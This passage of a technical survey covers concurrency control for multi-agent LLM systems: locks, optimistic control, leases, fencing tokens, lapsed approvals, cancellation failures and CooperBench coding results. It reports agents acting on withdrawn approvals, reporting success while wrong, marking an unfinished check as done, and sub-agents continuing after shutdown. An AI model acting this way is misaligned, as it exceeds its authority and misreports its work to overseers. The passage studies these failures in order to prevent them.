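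Optimistic control lets the agents work without locks and keeps each agent's writes in a private buffer. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If not, all its writes take effect together; otherwise, the system discards the attempt and the agent starts again. In the canary case, B had begun by reading the state of the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. B lost about 32 seconds of work, although only one setting in its canary was wrong.

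Locking and checking for conflicts before commit both work less well with language-model agents. A lock that a database transaction would hold for milliseconds can block other agents for minutes while a model reasons, and a failed check wastes minutes of paid inference. Agents also read far more than they use, for example by searching entire code repositories or listing everything in a cluster, so they hold more locks, have more reads to check, and are more likely to conflict. A live system may also have no private buffer where an agent can try out changes. An agent debugging a deployment has to change the real cluster to find out whether the change works, and if the system then cancels the agent, the system needs a way to undo the change.

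The system must also track what each agent has read. *S-Bus* logs every request for shared data, but on its main workload, agents made no new request for about 74% of the shared entries they referred to in a given step. They often relied on text already in their context. A log kept for the whole session covered nearly all the entries that agents said they had used.

Many tools offer a simpler form of optimistic control for a single write. Each record has a version number, and the tool accepts the write only if the number has not changed since the agent read the record. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested such checks on sixteen infrastructure operations while another process changed the data. In one operation, an agent had to promote a data snapshot that had passed validation. Either a new audit entry or a failed validation could move the record from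 version 17 to 18, but only the failed validation made promotion unsafe. A version check blocks the promotion in both cases.

The alternative is to check the condition that matters, such as "validated, permitted and not yet promoted", at the moment of writing. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the agents' actions and the condition check blocked none. Neither check allowed an unsafe write of a kind the conditions covered, but the condition check missed all five hazards that its conditions left out. Heng argues for rechecking everything an agent has read, which is safer when nobody can list every condition. The list is short for a refund, where the order must show nothing refunded and the fraud check must be clear.

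Zheng and colleagues also found that 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the version number, while none did when the software recorded the number as the agent read the data. Some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and occasionally it matched the new version, so the check passed. These were small models, and larger ones probably copy numbers more reliably, but recording the number in software removes the risk and adds almost no overhead.

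### Why merging does not settle a disagreement

Copy-and-merge is common for program code, although a merge can succeed and still break the program. The method is impossible for a live cluster or a payment service because nobody can make a private copy of either.

A fixed rule can combine the copies when agents only add things. The developers of deer-flow fixed its vanishing to-do list with such a rule, which merged new values into the list instead of replacing it. But the rule clashed with another component that defined the same list differently, so they also had to make the components agree on one definition. No fixed rule can combine "use PostgreSQL" with "use DynamoDB", because the project needs only one database.

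A language model could choose between conflicting edits, though perhaps not consistently. In *S-Bus*, Khan had GPT-4o-mini merge each of 45 pairs of conflicting edits twice, with identical instructions. For two thirds of the pairs, the two merged texts shared less than 60% of their words. Texts with different wording can still reflect the same decision, so this is better evidence that the model's wording varies than that its choices do.

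Preserving every agent's work can even make the result worse. In another *S-Bus* experiment, four agents edited one shared document, such as an investment plan. With version checks and retries, about twice as many edits got through as under last-write-wins, but a judging model found contradictions in all 90 of the final documents, compared with 77 of 90 without the checks. For example, one agent might set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%. Nobody compared this judge with human readers, but the result makes sense because version checks put the edits in order without deciding which agent has the authority to set the figure.

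### Telling the agent what changed

*CoAgent* proposes a method that relies on an agent's ability to understand a change and work out whether it matters, which a database transaction can't do.

1. Before the agents start, the framework ranks them in a fixed order. Suppose A, the repairer, comes before B, which builds the canary.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and what it writes, so the framework can keep track.
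3. The agents run at the same time. Each sees the changes made so far by agents that rank before it, but not by those that rank after it. Writes take effect immediately.
4. If A changes something that B has already read, the framework adds a notification with the new value to B's context. B decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
5. If writes arrive in the wrong order, the framework undoes the later-ranked ones and applies them again in the right order. To make this possible, each tool prepares a way to reverse its change before making it.
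6. Actions that nobody can reverse, such as payments and outside email, wait until every agent with an earlier rank has finished.

In the canary case, the framework notified B as soon as A repaired geo. B reread the image, kept the rest of its work and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair.

The fixed ranking prevents an endless exchange of corrections. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must then set *y* to half of *x*. Working in that order, they end with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2. If each agent were notified of the other's changes, they would keep halving their numbers forever. With a ranking, only the later agent receives notifications. It may first set *y* to 4, but it then learns that *x* is now 4, changes *y* to 2 and stops.

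For the shop's refund, this method is little better than taking turns. If billing ranks first, customer-message cannot pay until billing has finished. Customer-message then sees the $80 refund and pays nothing. The result is correct, but an impatient customer has had to wait for it.

### The ten contended workloads

*CoAgent* compares the methods on five office tasks from the WorkBench benchmark and five cluster-repair tasks from AIOpsLab, each paired with a second task written to collide with it. One of these pairs is the canary case. The paper ran every pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash for the agents. A run counted as correct if it met written conditions for a result that the two agents could have produced by running one after the other, in either order.

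| Method | Time on the canary case | Canary correct? | Average speed on all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | yes | 1× |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | no | about 1.5× |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | yes | 1.04× |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | yes | 0.93× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | yes | 1.4× |

Uncoordinated agents were the fastest but passed only 13% of trials. Locking was far more accurate, but it deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and so lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. Optimistic control discarded an average of 0.95 attempts per trial, was slower than taking turns, and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as taking turns and was about five percentage points less accurate.

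Those five points reflect the method's main assumption, that a notified agent correctly judges which of its steps the change affects. The proof that CoAgent's runs are serializable depends on this assumption. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received the notification and misjudged whether it mattered. A more capable model would probably make this mistake less often, but when it did, it would still report success, much as the agents in the canary case did. A 5% error rate may be acceptable for drafts that somebody will read, but an idempotency key is a better choice for payments because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

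The proof also requires every action on shared state to go through a tool that declares its reads and writes. This rules out free use of the command line, which is how many agents work on a cluster. The researchers therefore added an agent that builds suitable tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks. Agents with these tools passed 63 of the tasks, while agents using the command line passed 45. The improvement came partly from the tools' hints. For example, a tool for listing network ports includes a suggestion to compare them.

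The researchers designed every pair to collide, so the 13% does not measure how often uncoordinated agents succeed in ordinary work. The benchmarks' original tasks never competed for the same object. The tests also involved only two agents at a time, and more agents would mean more notifications to judge.

### A cheaper result with short tasks

Khan's June 2026 paper, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that prevention added much less overhead. It compared locking with snapshot isolation, in which each agent works from a fixed picture of the shared data. The usual form compares only what agents write, so it allows write skew. Khan's version also checked what an agent had read, but only if the agent wrote something.

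Agents worked on three kinds of task. In edit-review, an editor and a reviewer read and wrote the same document. In plan-execute, one agent wrote a plan and another carried it out. In triage, three agents reported a problem, set its priority and resolved it. Khan ran 100 sessions of each task under each method with GPT-4o, then repeated all 900 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare costs. The table gives the share of GPT-4o sessions with a stale read.

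| Method | Edit-review | Plan-execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3% came from triage sessions in which one agent read an old version of the ticket and passed the case on without writing anything, so the system had nothing to check. Snapshot isolation used about as many tokens as no control, although a more sensitive comparison found that it used roughly 8% more on one task. Locking clearly increased token use only on triage, by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude.

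The low overhead came with lost work. Khan's locking system dropped conflicting operations without retrying them, and on edit-review both methods rejected the reviewer's write in every session. This removed the stale read but left the document unreviewed. The 100% and 0% in the top row also resulted from the design, since Khan chose one task in which both agents had to read before either wrote and another in which they took turns.

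Optimistic control may have looked so much worse in *CoAgent* because its tasks collided in nearly every trial and each collision discarded an agent's whole attempt. In Khan's experiments, a collision wasted only one model response. A further test with GPT-4o-mini, in which rejected agents tried again, supports this explanation. The extra work rose with the share of attempts the system rejected, at about one repeated response per rejection. An operator can therefore limit the work repeated in retries by having agents save their work in small steps, provided each step makes sense without the next.

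How often an ordinary workflow needs any of this depends largely on whether its agents share data that changes. Khan ran six scenarios modelled on the published examples of two agent frameworks. The five without shared, changeable data had no stale reads in 500 sessions. The sixth, in which a planner, an executor and a monitor updated a common workspace, had stale reads in 90 of 100 sessions. Khan also searched the MAST traces, about half of which the detector could read, and found no stale reads in 600. Few of the systems that produced those traces had agents reading and rewriting the same data.

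The effect of a stale read depends on the agent's job. Khan took cases in which an agent had read an entry before anyone had filled it in, then ran the agent again with the finished entry. The reviewer reached a different verdict in all 43 cases, and the engineer resolving a ticket changed its answer in 18 of 33. The editor, which was writing a definition that did not depend on the entry, changed nothing in any of 100 cases. On this evidence, stale reads matter most for agents that check another agent's work.

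## Agents that act on authority they no longer hold

Permissions can go out of date, like data. An agent may read that it owns a task, spend five minutes reasoning, and act after the task has been reassigned. Suppose the shop's billing agent takes on an $80 refund and then stops responding. It may have crashed, it may be waiting for a slow model response, or it may have lost contact with the program that assigns tasks while still being connected to the payment service.

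The program can't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one. If it waits for a crashed agent, no agent is working on the refund. If it reassigns the refund and the first agent was only slow, both agents can pay it.

### One timeout, two kinds of error

The usual solution is a timeout, after which the program treats the agent as dead. Suppose the shop assigns 1,000 refunds and the agent crashes on ten of them. Of the other 990 runs, 900 finish within two minutes, 70 take two to five minutes, 18 take five to fifteen, and 2 take fifteen to thirty.

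| Timeout | Working agents replaced by mistake | Time before anyone takes over from a crashed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 90 | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 20 | 5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 30 minutes |

Longer timeouts produce fewer double owners but leave crashed agents' refunds unattended for longer. The last row has zero double owners only because no run in the example takes more than half an hour, which a real shop could not count on. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a timeout as just a guess that something is wrong.

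Heartbeats, short messages that an agent's harness sends at regular intervals, improve the guess, because the shop can time the gap between messages instead of the whole job. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for agents to report their state, a server marks an agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, or 50 seconds if the interval is 20 seconds. This allows for one lost message and some network delay. But heartbeats from an agent that has lost its connection never arrive, even if it is still working, and a hung agent may keep sending them.

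### Permission that runs out

A lease on a task is exclusive permission to do it that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea of leases for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a program file, for example, could reuse its copy for ten seconds without checking for changes. Anyone who wanted to change the file had to wait for the workstation's consent or, if it didn't answer, for the lease to run out. These leases were not exclusive, since several workstations could hold them on the same file.

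For the shop, a lease turns the guess into an agreement. The program promises not to reassign the refund before the lease ends, and the billing agent must stop by then unless it has renewed. This works only if the agent's lease never ends later than the program's. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the holder's side:

*t*(holder) = *t*(granted) − *d* − ε

Here *d* is the time the lease takes to arrive and ε is an allowance for differences between clocks. If a 60-second lease takes two seconds to arrive and the allowance is one second, the agent has 57 seconds. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same precaution for machines that run agents on supercomputers. Each machine renews its lease by heartbeat, counts the term from when it sent the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin.

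A shorter lease reduces the wait after a crash but needs more frequent renewal. In Gray and Cheriton's model of their file server, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what checking on every read would require, and longer leases saved little more. Ten seconds is too short for an agent whose model reasons for minutes, unless the harness renews the lease in the background. But the harness can keep renewing while the model is stuck rereading the same document, so it is prudent to require some sign of progress as well.

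### Electing one coordinator by majority

The program that grants leases can also crash. If a backup takes over when the original is slow but still running, the two may lease the same refund to different agents. Many systems therefore run several copies of the program and let them elect a leader, which needs votes from a majority of the copies.

With five coordinators, a leader needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least one coordinator, and each coordinator votes only once in an election, so two candidates cannot both win. If a network fault separates three coordinators from the other two, only the three can elect a leader. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, coordinators record each vote before signing it, so that a restart cannot cause one to vote twice. The textbook chapter *Distributed Lock Manager* lists ZooKeeper, etcd and Google's Chubby as lock services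 built on agreement algorithms of this kind, such as Raft and Paxos.

A majority of servers gives a lock less protection when the lock expires on each server by that server's own clock. Kleppmann showed this for Redlock, a locking method that uses five servers. One client gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so the lock expires there early, and a second client gets it from servers 3, 4 and 5. Both clients now have a majority. Redlock's designer, writing as antirez (2016), published a rebuttal. Kleppmann accepted some of its points but still concluded that Redlock is unsafe where two clients holding the lock at once would do serious harm.

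Even a faultless election does not stop a former leader, or an agent with an expired lease, from sending one more write.

### Token 33 and token 34

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants the lease. The holder sends its number with every request.

1. Agent A receives the lease with token 33 and then pauses.
2. The lease expires, and agent B receives it with token 34.
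3. B writes to the record. The resource stores 34 as the highest token it has seen.
4. A resumes and sends its write with token 33.
5. The resource compares 33 with 34 and rejects the write.

The resource has to enforce this rule because A cannot detect that it is late. Even if A checks the lease just before writing, it can pause between the check and the write, or the network can delay its request. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. If a payment service or database cannot compare tokens, the shop can put a gateway in front of it that does, as long as no agent can bypass the gateway.

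Tokens leave a gap if agents send them only with writes. A's late write may arrive after B has read the record but before B has written to it. The resource has not yet received B's token, 34, so it accepts A's change, and B then overwrites it. Kleppmann recommends using tokens for every access under the lock. If the resource stores the token from B's read, it can reject A's late write.

Fencing also doesn't prevent B from repeating what A did before it paused. If A had already paid the $80, B could use its valid token to pay again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore treats a newer number as proof of who may act now, but never as evidence that the earlier action did not happen. The shop needs both a token to keep out the late agent and an idempotency key to prevent the second payment.

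### The old plan that took DynamoDB offline

In October 2025, a late write with no such protection disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS) in its Northern Virginia region. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produced plans listing the addresses to use. Three independent workers called Enactors applied the plans, so that updates could continue if one failed. Before starting on a plan, a worker checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

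1. One worker passed this check and then met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second worker quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second worker started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first worker reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now live. All the addresses disappeared, and the system was left in a state in which no worker could apply another plan.

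This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the DNS information by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, nearly three hours after the failure began. Most of the resulting problems in other services were over by 2:20 p.m., but AWS did not finish restoring some clusters of Redshift, its data-analysis service, until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

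Each update was a database transaction, so two workers could not leave a record half old and half new. But the transaction did not check which plan was newer. If each record had stored the number of the newest plan applied to it and refused any lower number, it would have rejected the first worker's write, just as the resource rejects token 33. The clean-up needed a separate check that the plan it was deleting was not in use. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

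Leases prolonged the disruption. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, uses manager programs that hold a lease on each physical server and renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart managers, and they did not restore every lease until 5:28 a.m. A company with thousands of agents could run into the same problem if its lease service were down for longer than a lease lasts.

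### Approvals withdrawn while an agent works

A language-model agent can make the same mistake as the first worker, but with an approval instead of a plan, by acting on the approval after it stops being valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The prompt allowed the agent to make the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Some agents got no signal that this had happened, some got a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change.

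| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's filter refused some requests. The first column partly measures bad luck, since an agent without a signal could not discover that someone had withdrawn its approval. But rereading the records would have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those 14 runs and Sonnet completed 9. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

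A notice prevents most of these errors in the stronger models, but an approval can still lapse after the agent last checks it. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check the approval in the same step as the write. In a test with coding agents, the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live site after the agent had read it. Without the check, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live site in all twelve runs, and their code passed its tests, so nothing looked wrong. With the check, no agent published there, and in eleven of the twelve runs the agent instead published to a separately approved staging site, as its instructions allowed.

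In some frameworks, a more careful model would not prevent actions whose approval is no longer valid. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, can pause for a person to approve a tool call, but it does not recheck the approval or the data when it runs the call. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, LangChain carried out all 28 writes whose approval had become invalid during the pause, and the model had no turn between the change and the write in which to stop them.

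Waiting for a person makes such changes more likely. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent 9 of the 10 credits it is allowed. Agent A asks a person to approve one more, and agent B spends the last credit while the request is pending. If A acts on the approval when it arrives, spending reaches 11, although the request was within the limit when A made it. The system has to check the total again after the person answers. An approval can also arrive after the job has been stopped. In one of the stop failures listed in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the old request stays on the screen, and clicking "Allow" still runs a step.

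No one knows how often agents act on lapsed approvals in ordinary use. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists this problem among its 20 failure modes but gives no count. Santos-Grueiro found five published security advisories for real products in which an approval stayed in force after the thing it covered had changed. All five flaws have since been fixed. In one, a user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and the agent ran the new version under the old approval.

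When separate systems hold the approval and the data, one step cannot check both. For this case, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use reservation that expires, so someone must again choose a timeout. With sixteen workers writing to separate records from one program, almost no writes finished within a tenth of a second, about 99% finished within one second, and all finished within ten. But an agent can still use its reservation after someone withdraws the approval, so a longer timeout leaves more time for an unauthorised write.

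### Cancelled runs that finish and restarted runs that repeat

An operator who cancels an agent's run withdraws its authority, but the agent's action may still go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks using minimal programs without a language model. Each program performed one action, and Khan recorded whether that action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. If a framework had no built-in timeout, Khan set one externally. Another test paused a run after it had acted and then resumed it.

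| Framework | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a reported timeout | Repeats the action on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | yes | yes | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | yes | no |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | no |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | no |
| CrewAI | yes | no, but reports the timeout only after the action | no result |

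In the Python frameworks, the failures after cancellation came from tools running on a separate thread. Cancelling ended the wait for the tool's answer, but the tool kept running. In three of these frameworks, Khan also tried a tool that Python could interrupt, and it stopped cleanly. LangGraph repeated actions because it resumes a paused step from the beginning. These tests show that the frameworks permit such failures, but they don't measure how often the failures happen.

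Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that keeps a durable record of each completed step. Temporal did not repeat the action when it resumed, but actions still took effect after cancellations and timeouts. An action that sent heartbeats stopped when cancelled, because Temporal delivers cancellations in reply to heartbeats. An operator who adopts such an engine to prevent repeated actions still needs a way to block late ones.

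*Airlock* (2026) compares the stop functions of several systems, including A2A, a standard protocol for messages between agents from different makers. A2A 1.0 lets an operator cancel one task at a time, "but success is not guaranteed".

A restart can repeat an action even when each permission works only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user approves one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and sends the money, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a new token, and sends another $500, so it has acted twice on one approval even though it used each token only once.

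Xu and colleagues propose CapLease, a system that keeps a lasting record of the user's approval for a transfer. The record moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the agent contacts the bank, and to "committed" once the bank confirms. If the agent restarts between these two steps, it finds the record at "prepared" and retries with the same idempotency key. This prevents a second transfer only if the bank honours the key. The user can stop the transfer by withdrawing approval only while the record is still at "issued".

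### Claims and credentials that expire

Several 2026 designs build expiry into an agent's authority. They differ in what they limit.

| Design | What expires or ends | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| *LeaseGuard* (2026) | an agent's claim to a resource, such as a file path or a lock | the owner renews its claim, and displacing a live owner needs explicit authority |
| *AgentKernel* (2026) | a sub-agent's credential | it cannot outlast the parent agent's, and revoking the parent's revokes every credential below it |
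| *Agent Authenticator* (2026) | a sub-agent's mandate | its actions and expiry must fall within the parent's, and access tokens are short-lived |
| *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) | an approval for one action | it works once, and a relevant change cancels it, as when a shop blocks a supplier after approving its invoice |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that carry on unseen after an operator shuts down their supervising agent. The rules for sub-agents address this problem. A stop signal may never reach a sub-agent that has lost its connection. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a credential that needs no stop signal, because it expires within a known time after the parent stops sending heartbeats. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), this time limit depends on assumptions about timing and keys,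 so a wrong clock could extend it, as it could any lease.

None of these designs is yet a common standard. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites several Internet-Drafts (the working documents from which internet standards develop) on agent identity, delegation and token revocation. Some were still marked as work in progress in 2026.

Time-limited credentials also suit slow agents better than fast ones. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the number of actions an agent can take after losing its authority grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. An agent that makes five calls a second could make 300 more on a 60-second credential. A credential limited to 20 uses would allow at most 20, however fast the agent works. The paper's simulations matched these limits, and the paper advises against time-limited credentials for agents that make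 more than about ten calls a second.

A credential can also expire too early. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may outlast its task or expire partway through, and that people asked for approval too often grow tired and grant broad standing permission. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) favours checking authority at each access over checking once at the start, but acknowledges that a workflow may then fail halfway and have to undo part of its work. The shop could limit both problems by letting agents read orders on a long-lived credential and requiring a fresh, single-use approval only for the refund.

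## Parallel changes that merge cleanly and still conflict

Fencing tokens and version checks protect a record from a second writer. But two agents can have authority over the same decision without writing to the same record. Software is a good place to study this because anyone can run the combined program and see whether it works.

Coding agents often work on separate copies of the code, which a tool such as Git then merges. Git compares each copy with the version both agents started from. If only one agent changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed the same lines differently, Git reports a textual conflict that someone must resolve.

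In a semantic conflict, the agents change different lines, so the merge succeeds, but the changes don't work together. Suppose the shop has two agents write software for its fraud check. One writes a function that returns a list, and the other writes code that calls the function and expects a dictionary. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* is the source of this mismatch between list and dictionary.

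```python
# claims.py, written by agent A
def find_claims(email):
    return [c for c in CLAIMS if c["email"] == email]

# fraud.py, written by agent B
from claims import find_claims

def already_claimed(email, item):
    return item in find_claims(email)
```

Agent A's function returns a list of claim records, but Agent B's code expects a dictionary that maps each item name to its claim. B's check for "headphones" would find the entry in a dictionary, but in a list it compares the word with whole records and never finds a match. The program therefore runs without an error and clears every customer, including the one who claimed for the same headphones last month. Both agents' own tests can still pass, since B may have tested its function on a dictionary it made up.

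As in the canary case, the agents' writes don't overlap, but here both agents decide what `find_claims` returns. A decides when it writes the function, B decides differently when it writes a call to it, and nothing requires one to decide before the other.

A clean merge in Git does not establish that the merged code compiles, let alone that it does what its users want, as Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) point out in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*. They also found that comparing lists of edited files misses many of the textual conflicts that Git detects. They sampled 715 pairs of pull requests (proposed changes) that coding agents had open at the same time. Textual conflicts occurred in 167 pairs, and in 79 of those the two proposals had no edited file in common. The likely reason is that the agents had started from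 different versions of the program, so the merge also had to reconcile older changes that only one branch contained.

Comparing file lists also fails to catch duplicated work. Among nearly 7,000 pairs of pull requests with almost identical titles, about 80% had no file in common, so two agents may have been solving the same problem in different files. Git's check took a median of 0.02 seconds, so an operator can run it on every pair. Tests take longer, but the fault in the fraud check appears only when someone runs the merged program on a real claim.

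### Two features, two agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark for agents in this position. The researchers wrote sets of new features for 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages, then paired the features to make 652 tasks. Each agent gets one feature and its own copy of the code. It can't see the other agent's assignment or files, but it can send messages at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their work, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set to show that the features could coexist. But the separate reference solutions conflicted in 77% of the tasks, so agents could not rely on implementing their own feature in the obvious way.

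Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent assigned both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall may occur because each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If features pass or fail independently, a 68.6% success rate for two features implies that each passes about 83% of the time, so three would all pass 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below these, which suggests that the extra agents also interfered with one another.

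In the revised paper, presented in October, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Splitting the work therefore cannot explain most of the agents' failures. Weak programming cannot explain them either, because the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone.

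GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and results for later models are mixed. CooperBench (2026), the project's May report, gives success rates of 56% for a single agent and 51% for a pair sharing a Git repository. The pair's median time was 3 minutes 26 seconds, only 24 seconds shorter than the single agent's. A team with a lead agent and a shared task list reached about 62%. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.5. The gap between the single agent and the pair had thus shrunk to about five percentage points, though the shared repository may have helped as well as the newer model. On Claude Opus 4.6 the gap had not narrowed, with the single agent solving 26 of 47 tasks and the pair 13.

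In an audit of the benchmark, Du and colleagues judged 183 of the 652 tasks unfair because the tests required something agents could not determine from the written description. For example, one option was named `compress` in the description but `compression` in the test. Without these tasks, GPT-5.5's scores rise to 66% for a single agent, 59% for a pair and 74% for a team, but their order stays the same. Some of the excluded tasks had a semantic conflict in the assignments themselves. One feature for an image library required saved copies of a read-only file to stay read-only, and the other required them to be writable by default. No program can do both, so an agent that noticed the conflict could only ask whoever set the requirements.

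Du and colleagues did the audit while running their own system, Relic, on the benchmark. Relic solved 79% of the remaining tasks, but it ran on Opus 4.6 while the rival systems ran on GPT-5.5. The comparison on 47 tasks is fairer because every system used Opus 4.6. Relic's pairs solved 28, about the same as the single agent's 26 and more than twice as many as ordinary pairs. Its agents reviewed each other's changes, and both had to approve one merged program before submitting it, so they could find a semantic conflict before the final tests.

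### Agreeing on lines without agreeing on the design

In the January experiments, agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly affect their success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to build. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs, and successful pairs mentioned more line numbers and file paths. But one pair divided up the lines correctly and still failed because the agents never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

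The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had clearly stated what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. In one run, it promised to add a check at lines 100–104, later marked the check as done, and left it out.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange what they needed, as when one asked which approach the other preferred and got no reply.

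Fifty runs are too few to rank the causes firmly. The broken promise was also hard to catch because the other agent could not see its partner's copy. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste function signatures into their messages. A signature gives a function's name, its inputs and, in many languages, the type of its result. If agent A had sent B the line `find_claims(email) -> list`, B would have had enough information to write a correct search.

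Newer agents write better messages but often read them too late or not at all. In the shared-codebase study, which used Claude Opus 4.8, most conversations were about the right piece of code, and well over half reached a specific agreement on names, signatures or who would edit what. Yet agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. They checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of a turn.

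The conversations went better when the researchers gave each agent the other's full assignment. On tasks where both agents needed to change the same code, the agents named an owner for it in 85% of these conversations, and the share of runs with a conflict fell from 67% to 18%. Runs with a named owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. The agents chose whether to name an owner, so some of the difference may come from easier tasks. In 15% of the conversations, one agent wrote both features and the other withdrew. This settles who has authority but loses the benefit of having two agents.

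### What a single handoff recovers

The 155 tasks in the shared-codebase study imitate two developers who each have an agent change the same program without consulting each other. In the 70 complementary tasks, the two changes have to fit together, like the search and the fraud check. In the 85 contradictory tasks, both changes need the same code. For instance, two features may each use the second argument of one function, and the solution is to give each its own argument.

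The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which ran 50 of the contradictory tasks and 35 of the complementary ones. It gives token use relative to a single agent with both assignments.

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks passed | Cost | Complementary tasks passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with both assignments | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
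| Two in parallel, each told the other exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two in parallel with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| The same, with each other's assignments | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two turns each, alternating | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

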